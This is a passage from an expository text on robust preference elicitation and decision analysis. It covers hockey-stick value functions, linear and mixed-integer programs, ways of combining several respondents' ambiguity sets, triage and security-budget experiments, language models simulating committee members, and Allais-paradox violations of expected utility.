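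Suppose that (4, 0) and (0, 4) are each worth 3, and that raising both attributes by 1 can add at most 2 to the value of a design. Then (1, 2) could be worth as little as 2, because the hockey stick max(x + y − 1, 2) equals 3 at the first two designs and 2 at (1, 2). It can't be worth less than 2, because adding 0.5 to both its attributes adds at most 1 to its value and gives (1.5, 2.5), which is worth at least 3 since it lies on the segment between (4, 0) and (0, 4).

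The full calculation has to find the values of the options in the questions as well. Let θ stand for any of these options, or for the zero option, and let v(θ) be its unknown value. Each θ gets a hockey stick that passes through its value, with a list of slopes s(θ). This hockey stick must not fall below the value of any other option θ′:

v(θ′) ≤ max(v(θ) + ⟨s(θ), θ′ − θ⟩, v(θ)).

The condition holds if v(θ′) is below the slope or below the flat part. A linear program can require two inequalities at once, but it cannot require at least one of them. Haskell and colleagues add a variable z that must be 0 or 1, and a large constant M:

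v(θ′) ≤ v(θ) + ⟨s(θ), θ′ − θ⟩ + M·z and v(θ′) ≤ v(θ) + M·(1 − z).

When z = 0, the first inequality applies and the second is always true, and when z = 1 the reverse holds. Each answer adds the constraint v(W) ≥ v(Y), and one more hockey stick gives the value of the option under consideration. The result is a mixed-integer linear program. Ten questions involve up to 20 options. Adding the zero option gives up to 21 points and 420 ordered pairs, so the program can have 420 of these yes-or-no variables even before any new option is included.

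### A faster method

Wu, Haskell and colleagues avoid most of this work by finding the values in order, from best to worst. They start with an option that is at least as good as every option in the questions and set its value to 0, so all the other values are zero or negative. Then they repeat two steps:

1. For each option without a value, solve a linear program for the lowest value that is compatible with the options already valued. If the result is above the most recent value, reduce it to that value.
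2. Give the option with the highest result that value, and return to step 1.

This works because a hockey stick never falls below its flat part. The hockey stick through an option is therefore high enough at every option worth the same or less, so only strictly better options constrain it. At those options, the sloped part must be high enough, which removes the either-or choice. With 21 points, the method needs at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 linear programs. The mixed-integer version can require solving a number of linear programs that, in the worst case, grows exponentially with the number of pairs.

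In practice, commercial solvers do much better than the worst case. Wu, Haskell and colleagues timed both methods on comparisons between investments with 40 scenarios, and the two methods always found the same values.

| Comparisons | Ordering method, seconds | Mixed-integer program, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 26 | 16 |
| 50 | 143 | 81 |
| 60 | 239 | 261 |
| 70 | 379 | 500 |

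The ordering method is faster only when there are at least about 60 comparisons, more than most people would answer. Separating the respondent's answers from the options on offer probably helps more. Once the analyst has the values, evaluating a new option takes a few linear programs, about five for ten comparisons. To find the best option, the analyst uses bisection, as for certainty equivalents, and checks at each level whether any available option reaches that level. Each check is a convex problem, because the options that reach a given level form a region with flat sides, like the region above the segment from (4, 0) to (0, 4).

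The ordering method fails if the analyst allows a share of the answers to be reversed, because the limit on total reversals links all the options and the analyst can no longer value them one at a time.

### A test on security budgets

Haskell and colleagues applied the original method to the US Department of Homeland Security's problem of dividing antiterrorism money among ten cities. Their version has a budget of 400 million dollars and four attributes: property losses, deaths, air departures and bridge traffic, all converted to dollars. Each loss can be at a reduced, standard or increased level. Spending z million dollars on one attribute in one city offsets a loss of up to v·(1 − e^(−0.05z)) million, where the cap v ranges from 500 for New York to 50 for Seattle. Every city must receive at least 1 million for each attribute.

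The researchers simulated the department's answers with an exponential utility function of a weighted sum of the four losses, and did not question anyone there. The method received five answers, each a choice between two randomly generated options with three equally likely scenarios. A real official would have had to compare two tables of 12 losses each for each question.

They compared the resulting budget with one that minimizes the average loss. Each budget contains 40 amounts, and 38 are practically identical in both. The robust budget moves 16.4 million dollars from bridge traffic in Seattle to property in New York. The next table shows the effect in 1,000 simulated draws, in millions of dollars.

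| | Lowest average loss | Robust budget |
|---|---|---|
| New York, property | 62.5 | 78.8 |
| Seattle, bridge traffic | 60.0 | 43.6 |
| Average loss | 112.1 | 116.2 |
| Standard deviation of the loss | 37.5 | 32.9 |
| Average of the worst 10% of draws | 177.3 | 174.3 |
| Average of the worst 5% of draws | 183.8 | 180.9 |

The robust budget has a higher average loss but less variation and slightly smaller losses in the worst cases. The increase is 4.1 million on an average loss of 112 million, most of which no budget could prevent. Bridge losses in Newark, for example, run from 141 to 171 million, while spending there can offset at most 100 million. When Haskell and colleagues made spending far more effective, the average loss leveled off at about 93 million. Measured against the part that spending can prevent, the robust budget raises the average loss by about a fifth and lowers the worst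 losses by less than 2%.

Haskell and colleagues also state that the robust budget's losses dominate the other budget's in the second-order sense, which would make the robust budget better for everyone averse to risk. The dominance claim would be true only if larger losses were better. An option with a higher average loss can't dominate, because someone indifferent to risk prefers the alternative.

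The simulated department's five answers probably had little influence on the result. In a separate test, Haskell and colleagues repeated the calculation with twenty different sets of comparisons. With one, three or five comparisons per set, the budget was almost exactly the same every time, and it varied noticeably only with ten. The extra money for New York therefore seems to come from the general assumptions about ρ and the worst-case rule.

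More answers improved predictions, though not steadily. The researchers used the robust choice function to predict the simulated department's choices in 20 new pairs. It got 7 wrong after one to five answers, 4 after twenty, 6 after thirty and 2 after a hundred. Random guessing would get about 10 wrong. Computing time rose steeply, from about 2 minutes with one comparison to 28 minutes with eight and nearly 2 hours with ten.

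Since the simulated department follows expected utility, the experiment can't show any benefit from dropping that assumption. It does show one disadvantage, which is that a set based on fewer assumptions needs more answers. A fairer test would use respondents who violate the independence axiom and compare the results with those from an ambiguity set of utility functions.

### When the measure of risk is uncertain

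Banks and investment funds often compare options by a risk measure instead of a utility function. In the version Delage and Li use, ρ(Z) is the amount of cash one would have to add to the payoff Z to make it acceptable, so lower values are better. A well-known example is conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 20%. Delage and Li argue that no standard measure captures every investor's attitude to risk. They therefore keep all the measures that satisfy certain axioms and agree with the investor's comparisons, and choose the portfolio whose highest risk under any of these measures is lowest.

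Their most important extra axiom is translation invariance, under which adding 1 dollar to a payoff in every scenario reduces the required cash by 1 dollar. This axiom makes linear programs sufficient again. Suppose payoff X needs 3 dollars to become acceptable and payoff Y needs 5. With that cash added, both are acceptable, so by the diversification principle an equal mixture of them is too. That mixture contains 4 dollars of added cash, so an equal mixture of X and Y needs at most 4 dollars, the average of 3 and 5. The risk measure is therefore convex, and averages of convex functions are convex.

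The axiom also implies that becoming richer never changes a person's choice between two risks, which is often false. Someone with the utility function √y prefers 3 dollars for sure to an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing. If they are first given 100 dollars, they prefer the gamble. Delage and Li acknowledge that the axiom may limit their method to situations where risk aversion hardly changes with wealth. Haskell and colleagues drop the axiom to cover more people, so they need the either-or constraints.

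Before the investor answers any questions, the axioms allow a risk measure that equals the largest possible loss, so the worst-case rule judges every portfolio by its worst scenario. Each answer can make the rule less pessimistic. Delage and Li first solve a linear program that finds the highest possible risk of each payoff in the questions, then a smaller one that selects the portfolio. The adviser can repeat the second step whenever market data change, without questioning the investor again.

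Another optional axiom, law invariance, greatly affects the number of questions. Under this axiom, only the probabilities of the payoffs matter, not the scenarios in which they occur. Delage and Li suggest a question that can test it. Suppose a recession has a 50% chance. One investment loses 10% in a recession and gains 30% otherwise, while another has a 50% chance of each result whether or not there is a recession. A law-invariant investor finds them equally good, but someone who could lose their job in a recession may prefer the second.

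Expected utility with fixed probabilities always satisfies law invariance, but a general risk measure or choice function may not. If an investor accepts law invariance, each answer also applies to every rearrangement of the payoffs among equally likely scenarios. With 13 scenarios, there are more than six billion rearrangements. Delage and Li use a result about assignment problems to replace the resulting constraints with a manageable set.

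They tested the method in 5,000 simulated investment decisions, each with four stocks drawn from 335 large US companies and the previous 13 weekly returns as scenarios. The simulated investor's true measure put 90% of its weight on the expected loss and 10% on the average loss in the worst 20% of cases. With law invariance, the investor's valuations of about ten risky payoffs brought the portfolio close to the best one, but without it the method needed an impractical number. Wu, Haskell and colleagues found a similar pattern for quasi-concave choice functions. In a problem with five assets, their recommended portfolio matched the best one after slightly more than five comparisons with law invariance. Without it, the portfolio stopped changing only after more than twenty comparisons and was still slightly worse than the best.

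In both studies the simulated investor was law-invariant, so assuming law invariance could only help. The figure of ten in Delage and Li's test also refers to exact certainty equivalents. Narrowing one certainty equivalent to within 1% of its range takes about seven pairwise questions, so ten would take about 70.

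## Combining the answers of several respondents

Ann, Bob and Carol have to agree on one investment, and each of them will receive whatever it pays. The analyst asks all three the first question of the example, whether they prefer 10 dollars for sure or a 55% chance of 100 dollars. Ann and Bob take the 10 dollars, so their u(0.1) is between 0.55 and 1. Carol takes the lottery, so her u(0.1) is between 0.10 and 0.55.

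Three people can give different answers without anyone being mistaken, whereas an analyst who got both answers from one person would suspect a mistake. Suppose Ann and Bob share the utility function of the cautious respondent in the earlier sections, and Carol has u(y) = √y. Then all three answered truthfully. Between X, the certain 30 dollars, and Y, the coin flip for 10 or 100 dollars, Ann and Bob prefer X (expected utility 0.94 against 0.81) and Carol prefers Y (0.66 against 0.55). Further questions would let the analyst measure this disagreement more precisely but would not remove it.

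### Four ways to build a group set

The table shows four ways to turn the three individual ambiguity sets into one, with the result after the first question.

| Group set | Functions in it | u(0.1) | Lowest expected utility of X | Lowest expected utility of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | Plausible for at least one member | 0.10 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Intersection | Plausible for every member | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.775 |
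| Majority | Consistent with the majority's answer to each question | 0.55 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.775 |
| Equal weights | Averages of one plausible function per member | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.70 |

The union of the members' sets gives the cautious estimate. An option's lowest expected utility over the union is the lowest of the members' worst cases, so no member's expected utility can be lower, provided each member's true function is in that member's set. Haskell and colleagues recommend this approach for groups that cannot reach a consensus, and the least favorable member's function then guides the decision.

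In the example, however, the question does not shrink the union. Every function that Ann and Bob ruled out is still plausible for Carol, and vice versa, so the union is the set that the analyst started with, and the worst cases are still 0.30 and 0.55. The union loses a function only when every member rules it out, which makes the midpoint question a poor choice for this group. If the analyst had offered a choice between 10 dollars and a 25% chance of 100 dollars, all three would have taken the 10 dollars. The lowest possible u(0.1) would have risen to 0.25, and the worst cases of X and Y to about 0.42 and 0.63.

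A union can also have gaps. Suppose Carol next chooses between 10 dollars and a 32.5% chance of 100 dollars. Her u(0.1) is about 0.316, so she takes the lottery. The union then contains functions with u(0.1) up to 0.325 and functions with u(0.1) from 0.55, but none in between. A single linear program cannot search a set with a gap, so analysts replace the union with its convex hull, which adds every weighted average of the functions in it. This doesn't change any option's worst-case expected utility. If f and g are in the union, then for any λ between 0 and 1

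E[λf(X) + (1 − λ)g(X)] = λE[f(X)] + (1 − λ)E[g(X)],

which is never below the smaller of E[f(X)] and E[g(X)]. The added functions therefore never give an option its lowest value. (The analyst can also leave the sets separate, compute each member's worst case and take the lowest.)

The hull does matter when the analyst wants to know whether an option could be anybody's favorite. In the junction example, suppose one official cares only about accidents, another cares only about time, and the designs are (4, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 3). Neither official ranks (3, 3) first. But the average of their functions gives (3, 3) a value of 3 and each of the other designs a value of 2, so an analyst who searched the hull would report that (3, 3) could be someone's first choice.

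### False precision from disagreement

The intersection fixes u(0.1) at exactly 0.55, which makes it look like the most informative set in the table, but that figure comes only from the 55% chance in the question. If the question had offered a 40% chance, the three would have split in the same way, and the analyst would have concluded that u(0.1) is exactly 0.40. The intersection also gives Y an expected utility of exactly 0.775, although Ann's value for Y could be anything from 0.775 to 1 and Carol's anything from 0.55 to 0.775.

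Kadziński, Greco and Słowiński (2011), in *Selection of a Representative Value Function for Robust Ordinal Regression*, use a test that detects this. They require each chosen option to be better than the rejected one by at least ε, and use a linear program to find the largest ε that fits everyone's answers. In the example, u(0.1) would have to be at least 0.55 + ε for Ann and at most 0.55 − ε for Carol, so the largest ε is zero. They accept a common function only if ε can be positive, so they would conclude that none exists.

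Once Carol answers the question about the 32.5% chance, the intersection is empty even without this test, because u(0.1) cannot be both above 0.55 and below 0.325. The intersection will also become empty for any group whose members truly differ if the analyst asks enough precise questions, leaving no usable set.

Pooling everyone's answers makes more sense when the members are experts with separate knowledge. Kadziński and colleagues suggest it for long lists of options where each expert judges only a few. They treat the pooled answers as those of one fictitious decision maker. Even then, the pooled set can imply conclusions that no member has endorsed. If Ann prefers A to B and Bob prefers B to C, every function in the intersection ranks A above C, although Ann may know nothing about C and Bob nothing about A. When the answers conflict, Kadziński and colleagues either look for the statements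 that cause the conflict or build a function for the largest group of members whose answers agree. In the example, that group is Ann and Bob, so the function ignores Carol's answer.

### Following the majority

Majority answers are always consistent if the questions concern a single amount. If the analyst keeps asking about 10 dollars, the majority's answers converge on the median of the three members' utilities for that amount. Majority answers about several amounts can contradict each other. The next table gives the utilities of three other respondents, Dan, Eve and Finn, for each sure amount. All three have increasing concave utility functions.

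| Question | Dan | Eve | Finn | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dollars or a 58% chance of 100 | Sure (0.60) | Sure (1) | Lottery (0.25) | Sure |
| 60 dollars or an 82% chance of 100 | Lottery (0.80) | Sure (1) | Lottery (0.75) | Lottery |
| 80 dollars or a 97% chance of 100 | Lottery (0.90) | Sure (1) | Sure (1) | Sure |

The majority's answers require u(0.2) ≥ 0.58 and u(0.8) ≥ 0.97. A concave function that meets both bounds has u(0.6) ≥ 0.84, but the majority also chose the lottery over 60 dollars, which requires u(0.6) ≤ 0.82. No concave function fits all of these answers, so an analyst who saw only the majority's answers might wrongly conclude that someone in the group seeks risk.

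Majority preferences can also form a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century. Three people with different rankings may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. The only functions that fit these majorities give all three options the same utility, so disagreement again looks like precise knowledge.

### Necessary and possible preferences

Merging the respondents' sets of plausible utility functions too early hides whether an unsettled comparison comes from disagreement or from too few questions. Robust ordinal regression, a method for ranking options on several criteria, distinguishes these two causes. Corrente, Greco and Słowiński (2012) define its two basic relations in *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations*. Option A is necessarily preferred to option B if every function that fits the person's answers gives A at least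 as high a value as B, and possibly preferred if at least one such function does.

Greco and colleagues (2012), in *Robust ordinal regression for multiple criteria group decision*, extended the method to groups under the name UTAGMS-GROUP. The analyst works out both relations for each member separately, then checks whether each relation holds for all members or for at least one. This gives four group results, from "necessary for all" to "possible for at least one". The original method uses sums of one curve per criterion, but the definitions work equally well for expected utility. After the first question, Ann, Bob and Carol's answers have these consequences:

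| Is the sure amount at least as good? | Ann and Bob | Carol | Group result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dollars or a 50% chance of 100 | Necessarily | Necessarily | Necessary for all |
| 50 dollars or a 70% chance of 100 | Necessarily | Possibly | Necessary for some, possible for all |
| 10 dollars or a 60% chance of 100 | Possibly | No | Possible for some |

Asking Carol another question could turn the second row into agreement. Her u(0.5) is about 0.71, so she would choose the 50 dollars over the 70% chance. In the choice between 10 dollars and a 55% chance, Ann and Bob's answer already makes the 10 dollars necessarily at least as good for them, and Carol's makes the lottery necessarily at least as good for her. The analyst can stop asking about that pair and let the members discuss it.

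A preference is necessary for all members exactly when it holds under every utility function in the union of their sets, and possible for at least one member exactly when it holds under some function in that union. But the union does not show which member each function came from, so it is not enough to determine whether a preference is necessary for at least one member or possible for all.

Members who find four relations confusing may want a single score for each option. Kadziński and colleagues therefore select one representative function. If the members' answers are compatible, this function maximizes the difference in value between two options when everyone necessarily prefers the same one, and minimizes it when nobody can tell which is better. If the answers conflict, the difference depends on how many members share the preference. Members can compare this compromise with their own preferences,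 but it does not guarantee anyone a minimum utility.

### Utilities on a common scale

Suppose the analyst learns Ann's and Carol's utility functions exactly and has to advise only them, not Bob. The only remaining uncertainty is how to combine the two functions, and the usual rules still give different answers.

| Rule | X: 30 dollars for sure | Y: even chance of 10 or 100 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
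| Lowest expected utility of any member | 0.55 | 0.66 | Y |
| Lowest certainty equivalent of any member | 30 dollars | 17 dollars | X |
| Largest regret of any member | 0.11 | 0.14 | X |
| Sum of utilities, with u(0) = 0 and u(100 dollars) = 1 | 1.49 | 1.46 | X |
| Sum of utilities, with u(0) = 0 and u(30 dollars) = 1 | 2.00 | 2.06 | Y |

A common objection to worst-case rules for groups is that the most pessimistic member can dominate, but the dominant member need not be the most cautious. In the table, it is Carol, who is the least averse to risk. Her utility curve is below Ann's at every amount between 0 and 100 dollars, so she always has the lower expected utility, and the worst-case rule would recommend whatever she prefers even if a hundred people like Ann joined the group. For payoffs from 10 to 100 dollars, a worst-case rule that uses certainty equivalents follows Ann instead, because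 she values every such lottery at no more than Carol does.

The last two rows show that the recommendation depends on the normalization. Setting both members' utility to 0 at nothing and 1 at 100 dollars implies that gaining 100 dollars is worth the same to each of them. Setting it to 1 at 30 dollars instead implies this about 30 dollars, and the recommendation switches from X to Y even though neither member's preferences have changed. The scale of utility is only a convention for one person, but in a group it determines how much each member's gains and losses count, so convention is not a good reason for choosing one scale over another.

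No pairwise question that concerns only a respondent's own outcomes can establish how strongly she cares compared with another respondent. If Carol cared twice as much as Ann about every outcome, she would still give the same answers as Ann. *Preference Elicitation and Aggregation to Aid with Patient Triage* (Johnston, Blessenohl and Vayanos, 2020) explicitly assumes a common scale and cites Amartya Sen for a defense. An analyst may also have outside evidence, for example that 100 dollars is a week's food for one respondent and pocket change for another.

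A rule that every member must find an option at least as good as a benchmark requires no comparison between people. Certainty equivalents don't depend on how each member's utility is scaled, but they compare people in dollars, and a dollar is worth less to richer members.

### The worst-off member or the sum

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defense of judging options by how well the worst-off person does. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked what principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in society or even the probability of each place. He argued that they would protect themselves against the worst position because they might end up in it. Applied to a committee, the argument supports the option under which the least satisfied member does best, however many other members prefer a different one.

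This defense fits the union only loosely. Rawls was concerned with a society's basic institutions, and he measured people's positions by things like income and rights, partly to avoid comparing utilities. In the table, Carol has the lowest utility because her curve is less bent than Ann's, but that doesn't mean she is worse off. If Carol were the richer of the two, the worst-case rule would favor her over Ann, the person Rawls wanted to protect.

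The case for a weighted sum comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. He assumed that each member follows expected utility theory, that the group's own preferences do too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, plus a constant.

The last assumption means that the group's expected utility depends only on the list of the members' expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries mixes both these lists and the group's expected utilities in the same proportion. The group's expected utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant. If the group also prefers whatever all its members prefer, the weights can be positive.

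Kenneth Arrow showed that no method of combining rankings can satisfy five plausible requirements at once. Vetschera, Sarabando and Dias (2014), in *Levels of incomplete information in group decision models*, cite Ralph Keeney's finding that a weighted sum of utilities satisfies very similar requirements.

Critics of Harsanyi mostly reject the assumption that a group should follow expected utility theory. Suppose Ann and Carol both need the only available kidney, which is worth 1 to whoever receives it. Giving it to Ann, giving it to Carol and tossing a coin all produce an expected sum of 1, so a group that weights them equally is indifferent. Many people think the coin toss is fairer. The worst-case rule also selects the toss, which gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, while either direct choice leaves someone with 0. But a group that likes the two direct choices equally and prefers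 a coin toss between them violates the independence axiom.

Maximizing the sum can also mean a large loss for one member in exchange for small gains for the others. If a decision raises the utility of ten members by 0.1 each and lowers an eleventh's by 0.9, the total goes up by 0.1. And Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the problem of comparing utilities between people remains.

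### A region of weights

An analyst can compromise by choosing a range of acceptable weights and using the worst case within it. If the range includes all nonnegative weights that add up to 1, the worst case can put all the weight on the least satisfied member, which gives the same result as the union. If the range contains only one set of weights, the result is an ordinary weighted sum.

With Ann, Bob and Carol, capping each weight at one half changes the advice. The worst case becomes the average of the two lowest utilities, which is (0.55 + 0.94)/2, or about 0.745, for X and (0.66 + 0.81)/2, or about 0.73, for Y. The group therefore chooses X, which Ann and Bob prefer. Without the cap, the worst-case rule would have chosen Y, because X gives Carol a utility of only 0.55.

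In *Robust and Stochastically Weighted Multiobjective Optimization Models and Reformulations*, Hu and Mehrotra developed this idea for experts who disagree about the importance of several criteria. Their method, McRow, finds the decision with the lowest weighted sum of costs under the least favorable weights in a given region. They prove that this worst-case cost increases as the region grows, and apply a version with random outcomes to disaster planning and agricultural revenue. A region can be useful even with one expert because, as *Robust Multivariate Risk-Averse Optimization* points out, the expert's weights can differ greatly depending on the method used to elicit them.

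The choice of region can matter more than anything the analyst learns about the members. Vetschera and colleagues simulated groups of three to nine people with random, unrelated utilities for up to 20 options. They then counted how many options could still have the highest weighted sum, given what the analyst knew. These are the averages for 20 options:

| Known about the members | Weights allowed | Three members | Nine members |
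|---|---|---|---|
| Exact utilities | Equal | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rankings of the options and of the gaps between neighbors | Equal | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Rankings of the options only | Equal | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Exact utilities | None above one half | 3.1 | 13.7 |
| Exact utilities | Any | 5.3 | 14.1 |
| Rankings of the options only | Any | 6.9 | 15.7 |

With nine members, simple rankings and equal weights leave fewer than five candidates, while exact utilities and unknown weights leave about 14. A group of that size would therefore gain more from agreeing on its weights than from answering more questions about the options. Limiting each weight to one half helped the group of three but makes almost no difference with nine members, because few random weights exceed that limit. Members of real groups usually agree more than these simulated ones, and Vetschera and colleagues found that agreement reduces the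 number of candidates.

The simulation also shows that the scale can make the group's ranking unstable. Each member's utilities ran from 0 for the worst available option to 1 for the best, so removing an option could change a member's scale. When the researchers removed one option at a time, about a quarter of the possible reversals in the group's ranking occurred. Fixing the scale to outcomes that do not depend on the available options, such as 0 and 100 dollars, would prevent this, but it would still not justify comparing utilities between members.

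### Tests on patient triage

Johnston and colleagues designed their method for hospital committees that had to decide who received intensive care during the COVID-19 pandemic. It keeps a separate ambiguity set for each member, adds up the members' utilities, and recommends the policy with the smallest worst-case regret for the group. It also selects whom to ask, so a member whose preferences could change the recommendation receives more questions.

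The experiment used 25 policies created to rank patients by age and waiting time. Each policy had 15 results, including life-years saved and survival rates by age group, estimated from British data from April to July 2020. Two simulated committee members answered up to ten questions between them. In ten runs, the method chose each question based on earlier answers, and its worst run ended with less regret than the best run with random questions.

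This is good evidence for the way the method chooses questions, but it comes from a committee of only two simulated people. The researchers list larger committees and dishonest answers as problems for future work. The scale of each member's weights also remains uncertain, since the weight on a result could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Halving all of a member's weights would not change any of their answers, but it would halve their influence on the sum. When the members favor different policies, no number of pairwise answers can reduce the worst-case regret to zero.

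Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) later ran an experiment with real people, reported in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*. They recruited 250 workers through an online marketplace and kept 193 after attention checks. Each person compared triage policies 21 times. An algorithm that plans for the worst case chose ten of the pairs, and another ten were random. The last question compared the policy recommended from the answers to the algorithm's questions with the one recommended from the answers to the random questions. Of the 155 people who preferred one of these two policies, 94 chose the one based on the algorithm's questions and 61 chose the other.

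The program made recommendations to individuals, so the experiment doesn't test any way of combining people's answers, but it does show how much they differed. On the algorithm's questions, 128 of the 193 respondents gave a series of answers that nobody else gave. Mistakes can explain some of this variety. If all 193 had shared the same preferences but answered wrongly 11% of the time, the rate estimated earlier for choices between gambles, about 30 of them would still have given a unique series. With errors 20% of the time, the number would be about 65. Real disagreement therefore most likely explains much of the rest.

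The sample also illustrates the objection that respondents may not represent the people affected. Among the participants, 82% were white, 78% were under 40 and only 6% were 50 or older, although the policies rank patients partly by age. About half worked in healthcare. A union of their ambiguity sets would protect only views held by someone in the sample, and might include few of older patients' concerns.

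Random sampling would reduce this problem but not solve it for the union. If 5% of a population holds some unusual view, a random sample of 20 people has a 36% chance of missing it, and it takes 59 people to bring that chance below 5%. Each new respondent can also widen the union, so the worst case tends to get worse as the survey grows. An average stabilizes as the sample grows, so it better summarizes a large population. The union is better suited to a small committee where every member is present and has a claim to protection.

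### Weights from language models

Some researchers have tried to avoid the survey by having language models play the respondents. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with small models from the Qwen3.5 family. Three copies of a model played the intake staff, doctor and scheduler of an outpatient clinic, and rated the importance of patients' waiting time, idle time and overtime. At first, in all 12 combinations of role and clinic condition, each role put more weight on its own concern than the others did. After three rounds of exchanging scores, this was still clearly true in only three combinations. When the roles exchanged arguments as well, it was clearly true in only one. Simple averaging moved the ratings closer together but kept the differences between roles.

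The models chose between pairs of opening schedules for an emergency department. They picked the same schedule in both presentation orders for only 19% to 61% of the pairs, depending on the model and role. In four of six cases, there was no clear evidence that the schedules' waiting times and opening hours helped predict the choices beyond the order of presentation.

Boresta and colleagues then used Hu and Mehrotra's method to compare decisions based on average weights with decisions based on the worst case. The decisions differed in 10 of 16 clinic problems and 5 of 6 emergency department problems. In one clinic problem, the worst-case schedule cut patients' total waiting time from 50 to 23 minutes but raised overtime from 6 to 16 minutes. For the clinic, the researchers set a separate range for each weight, so the region can include combinations that no model produced. Such combinations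 can make the worst case worse, unlike the averages in a convex hull. They do not claim that any of the weights match those of real patients or staff.

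## When the respondent does not fit the model

A respondent can answer every question carefully and still contradict every utility function. Repeating the questions doesn't help, because the respondent gives the same answers for the same reasons. The economist Maurice Allais presented the best-known case at a meeting in 1952. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), the attendees whose choices violated expected utility theory included Paul Samuelson, Milton Friedman and Kenneth Arrow, who all later won the Nobel prize in economics.

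### The Allais choices

With the dollar amounts in *Mathematical Structure of Quantum Decision Theory* (2008), the two choices are:

- 1 million dollars for sure, or a lottery with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing
- an 11% chance of 1 million, or a 10% chance of 5 million, with nothing otherwise in both cases

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of 5 million in the second. Let the utility of nothing be 0, of 1 million be a, and of 5 million be 1. The first preference means a > 0.10 + 0.89a, so a is above 10/11. The second means 0.10 > 0.11a, so a is below 10/11.

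Kahneman and Tversky's choices between 3,000 and 4,000, described earlier, show the same conflict. With u(4,000) = 1, the 80% of subjects who preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000 must have u(3,000) > 0.8. The 65% who preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000 must have u(3,000) < 0.8.

If one respondent gives both answers, a linear program won't detect the contradiction, because u(3,000) = 0.8 satisfies both inequalities when they are written with ≥ and ≤. The smallest error budget is therefore zero, and the analyst would wrongly infer indifference, as with opposite answers to a repeated question.

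Suppose the respondent would also take a certain 3,000 over an 85% chance of 4,000. No utility function fits both that answer and the choice of a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. But a total error margin of 0.0125 is enough to reconcile them, because the smaller probabilities in the latter choice also shrink the differences in expected utility. With a total margin of 0.05, u(3,000) can be anything from 0.8 to 1, and every function in that set ranks the 25% chance of 3,000 at least as high as the 20% chance of 4,000. The analyst would therefore recommend the 25% chance of 3,000, even though the respondent turned it down and would do so again.

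### Pattern or noise

Random mistakes can produce some Allais-type answers even from people who follow expected utility. A respondent with u(3,000) = 0.9 whose errors follow the logit model with σ = 0.05 would choose the certain 3,000 over the 80% chance about 88% of the time. The difference in utility in the second choice is only a quarter as large, so they would choose the 25% chance of 3,000 just 62% of the time. They would give the Allais pair of answers in 33% of attempts and the opposite pair in 7%, so a count of inconsistent answers would make these random errors look like a systematic violation.

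McGranaghan and colleagues made this objection in 2024, and found no systematic effect when they asked people to value lotteries instead of choosing between them. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that errors of this kind can weaken a majority but not reverse it. They therefore count a violation only if more than half the choices favor the sure amount in the first problem and more than half favor the riskier lottery in the second. Kahneman and Tversky's result meets this standard.

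A recent survey by McGranaghan and colleagues found the Allais pattern in 41% of 143 experimental designs and the opposite reversal in 7%. In their own experiments, the figure is 10% for each direction. The results may depend heavily on the amounts and probabilities. Earlier researchers mostly chose sure amounts worth 75% to 100% of the lottery's average payoff, where a reversal is most likely. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated one person who distorts probabilities and found the Allais pattern in only 383 of 3,645 combinations of amounts and probabilities.

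Expected utility can fit even Kahneman and Tversky's percentages if the model allows for enough error. Suppose 70% of people truly preferred the 3,000, always chose it in the first problem and tossed a coin in the second. If the other 30% preferred the 4,000, chose it two times out of three in the first problem and always chose it in the second, then 80% of choices in the first problem would be for the 3,000 and 65% in the second would be for the 4,000, exactly as reported. Echenique and Tserenjigmid tested a criterion that permits errors like these on simulated choices that did violate expected utility. The criterion detected the violation in 3 of 10,000 simulations, while their majority test detected it in 9,727.

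### The same options in other words

Kahneman and Tversky also asked people to imagine that they had been given 1,000 and had to choose between 500 more for sure and an even chance of 1,000 more or nothing. Of 70 people, 84% took the sure amount. Another group imagined receiving 2,000 and choosing between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. Of these 68 people, 69% gambled. Both groups faced the same choice, between ending up with 1,500 for sure and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, so no utility function of the final amount can represent both majority preferences. Most people seem to have treated the initial gift as their reference point and judged the options as gains or losses from there.

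The type of question also affects which preferences people express. In a 1971 experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered 173 people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. They also asked them to put a price on each bet. Every time they chose the safer bet, 127 of the people had put a higher price on the riskier one. An analyst who measured certainty equivalents would rank the bets differently from one who asked pairwise questions.

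Results like these led Slovic and others to argue that people often construct their preferences while answering, using whatever the question makes prominent. If so, there may be no settled utility function to find, and a shrinking ambiguity set partly reflects the analyst's choice of wording. Consistent answers to one type of question don't rule this out. Before letting an answer determine a large decision, the analyst can ask the question again in terms of losses instead of gains, then show the respondent any disagreement between the two answers.

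*Bringing Order to the Cognitive Fallacy Zoo* (2018) classifies the Allais paradox as a framing effect, on the grounds that people give different answers to equivalent problems. But the two problems are equivalent only for someone who accepts the independence axiom. Those who reject it can reply that the problems offer different options, whereas in the example with the initial gift the options are identical.

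### Advice for people who accept the axioms

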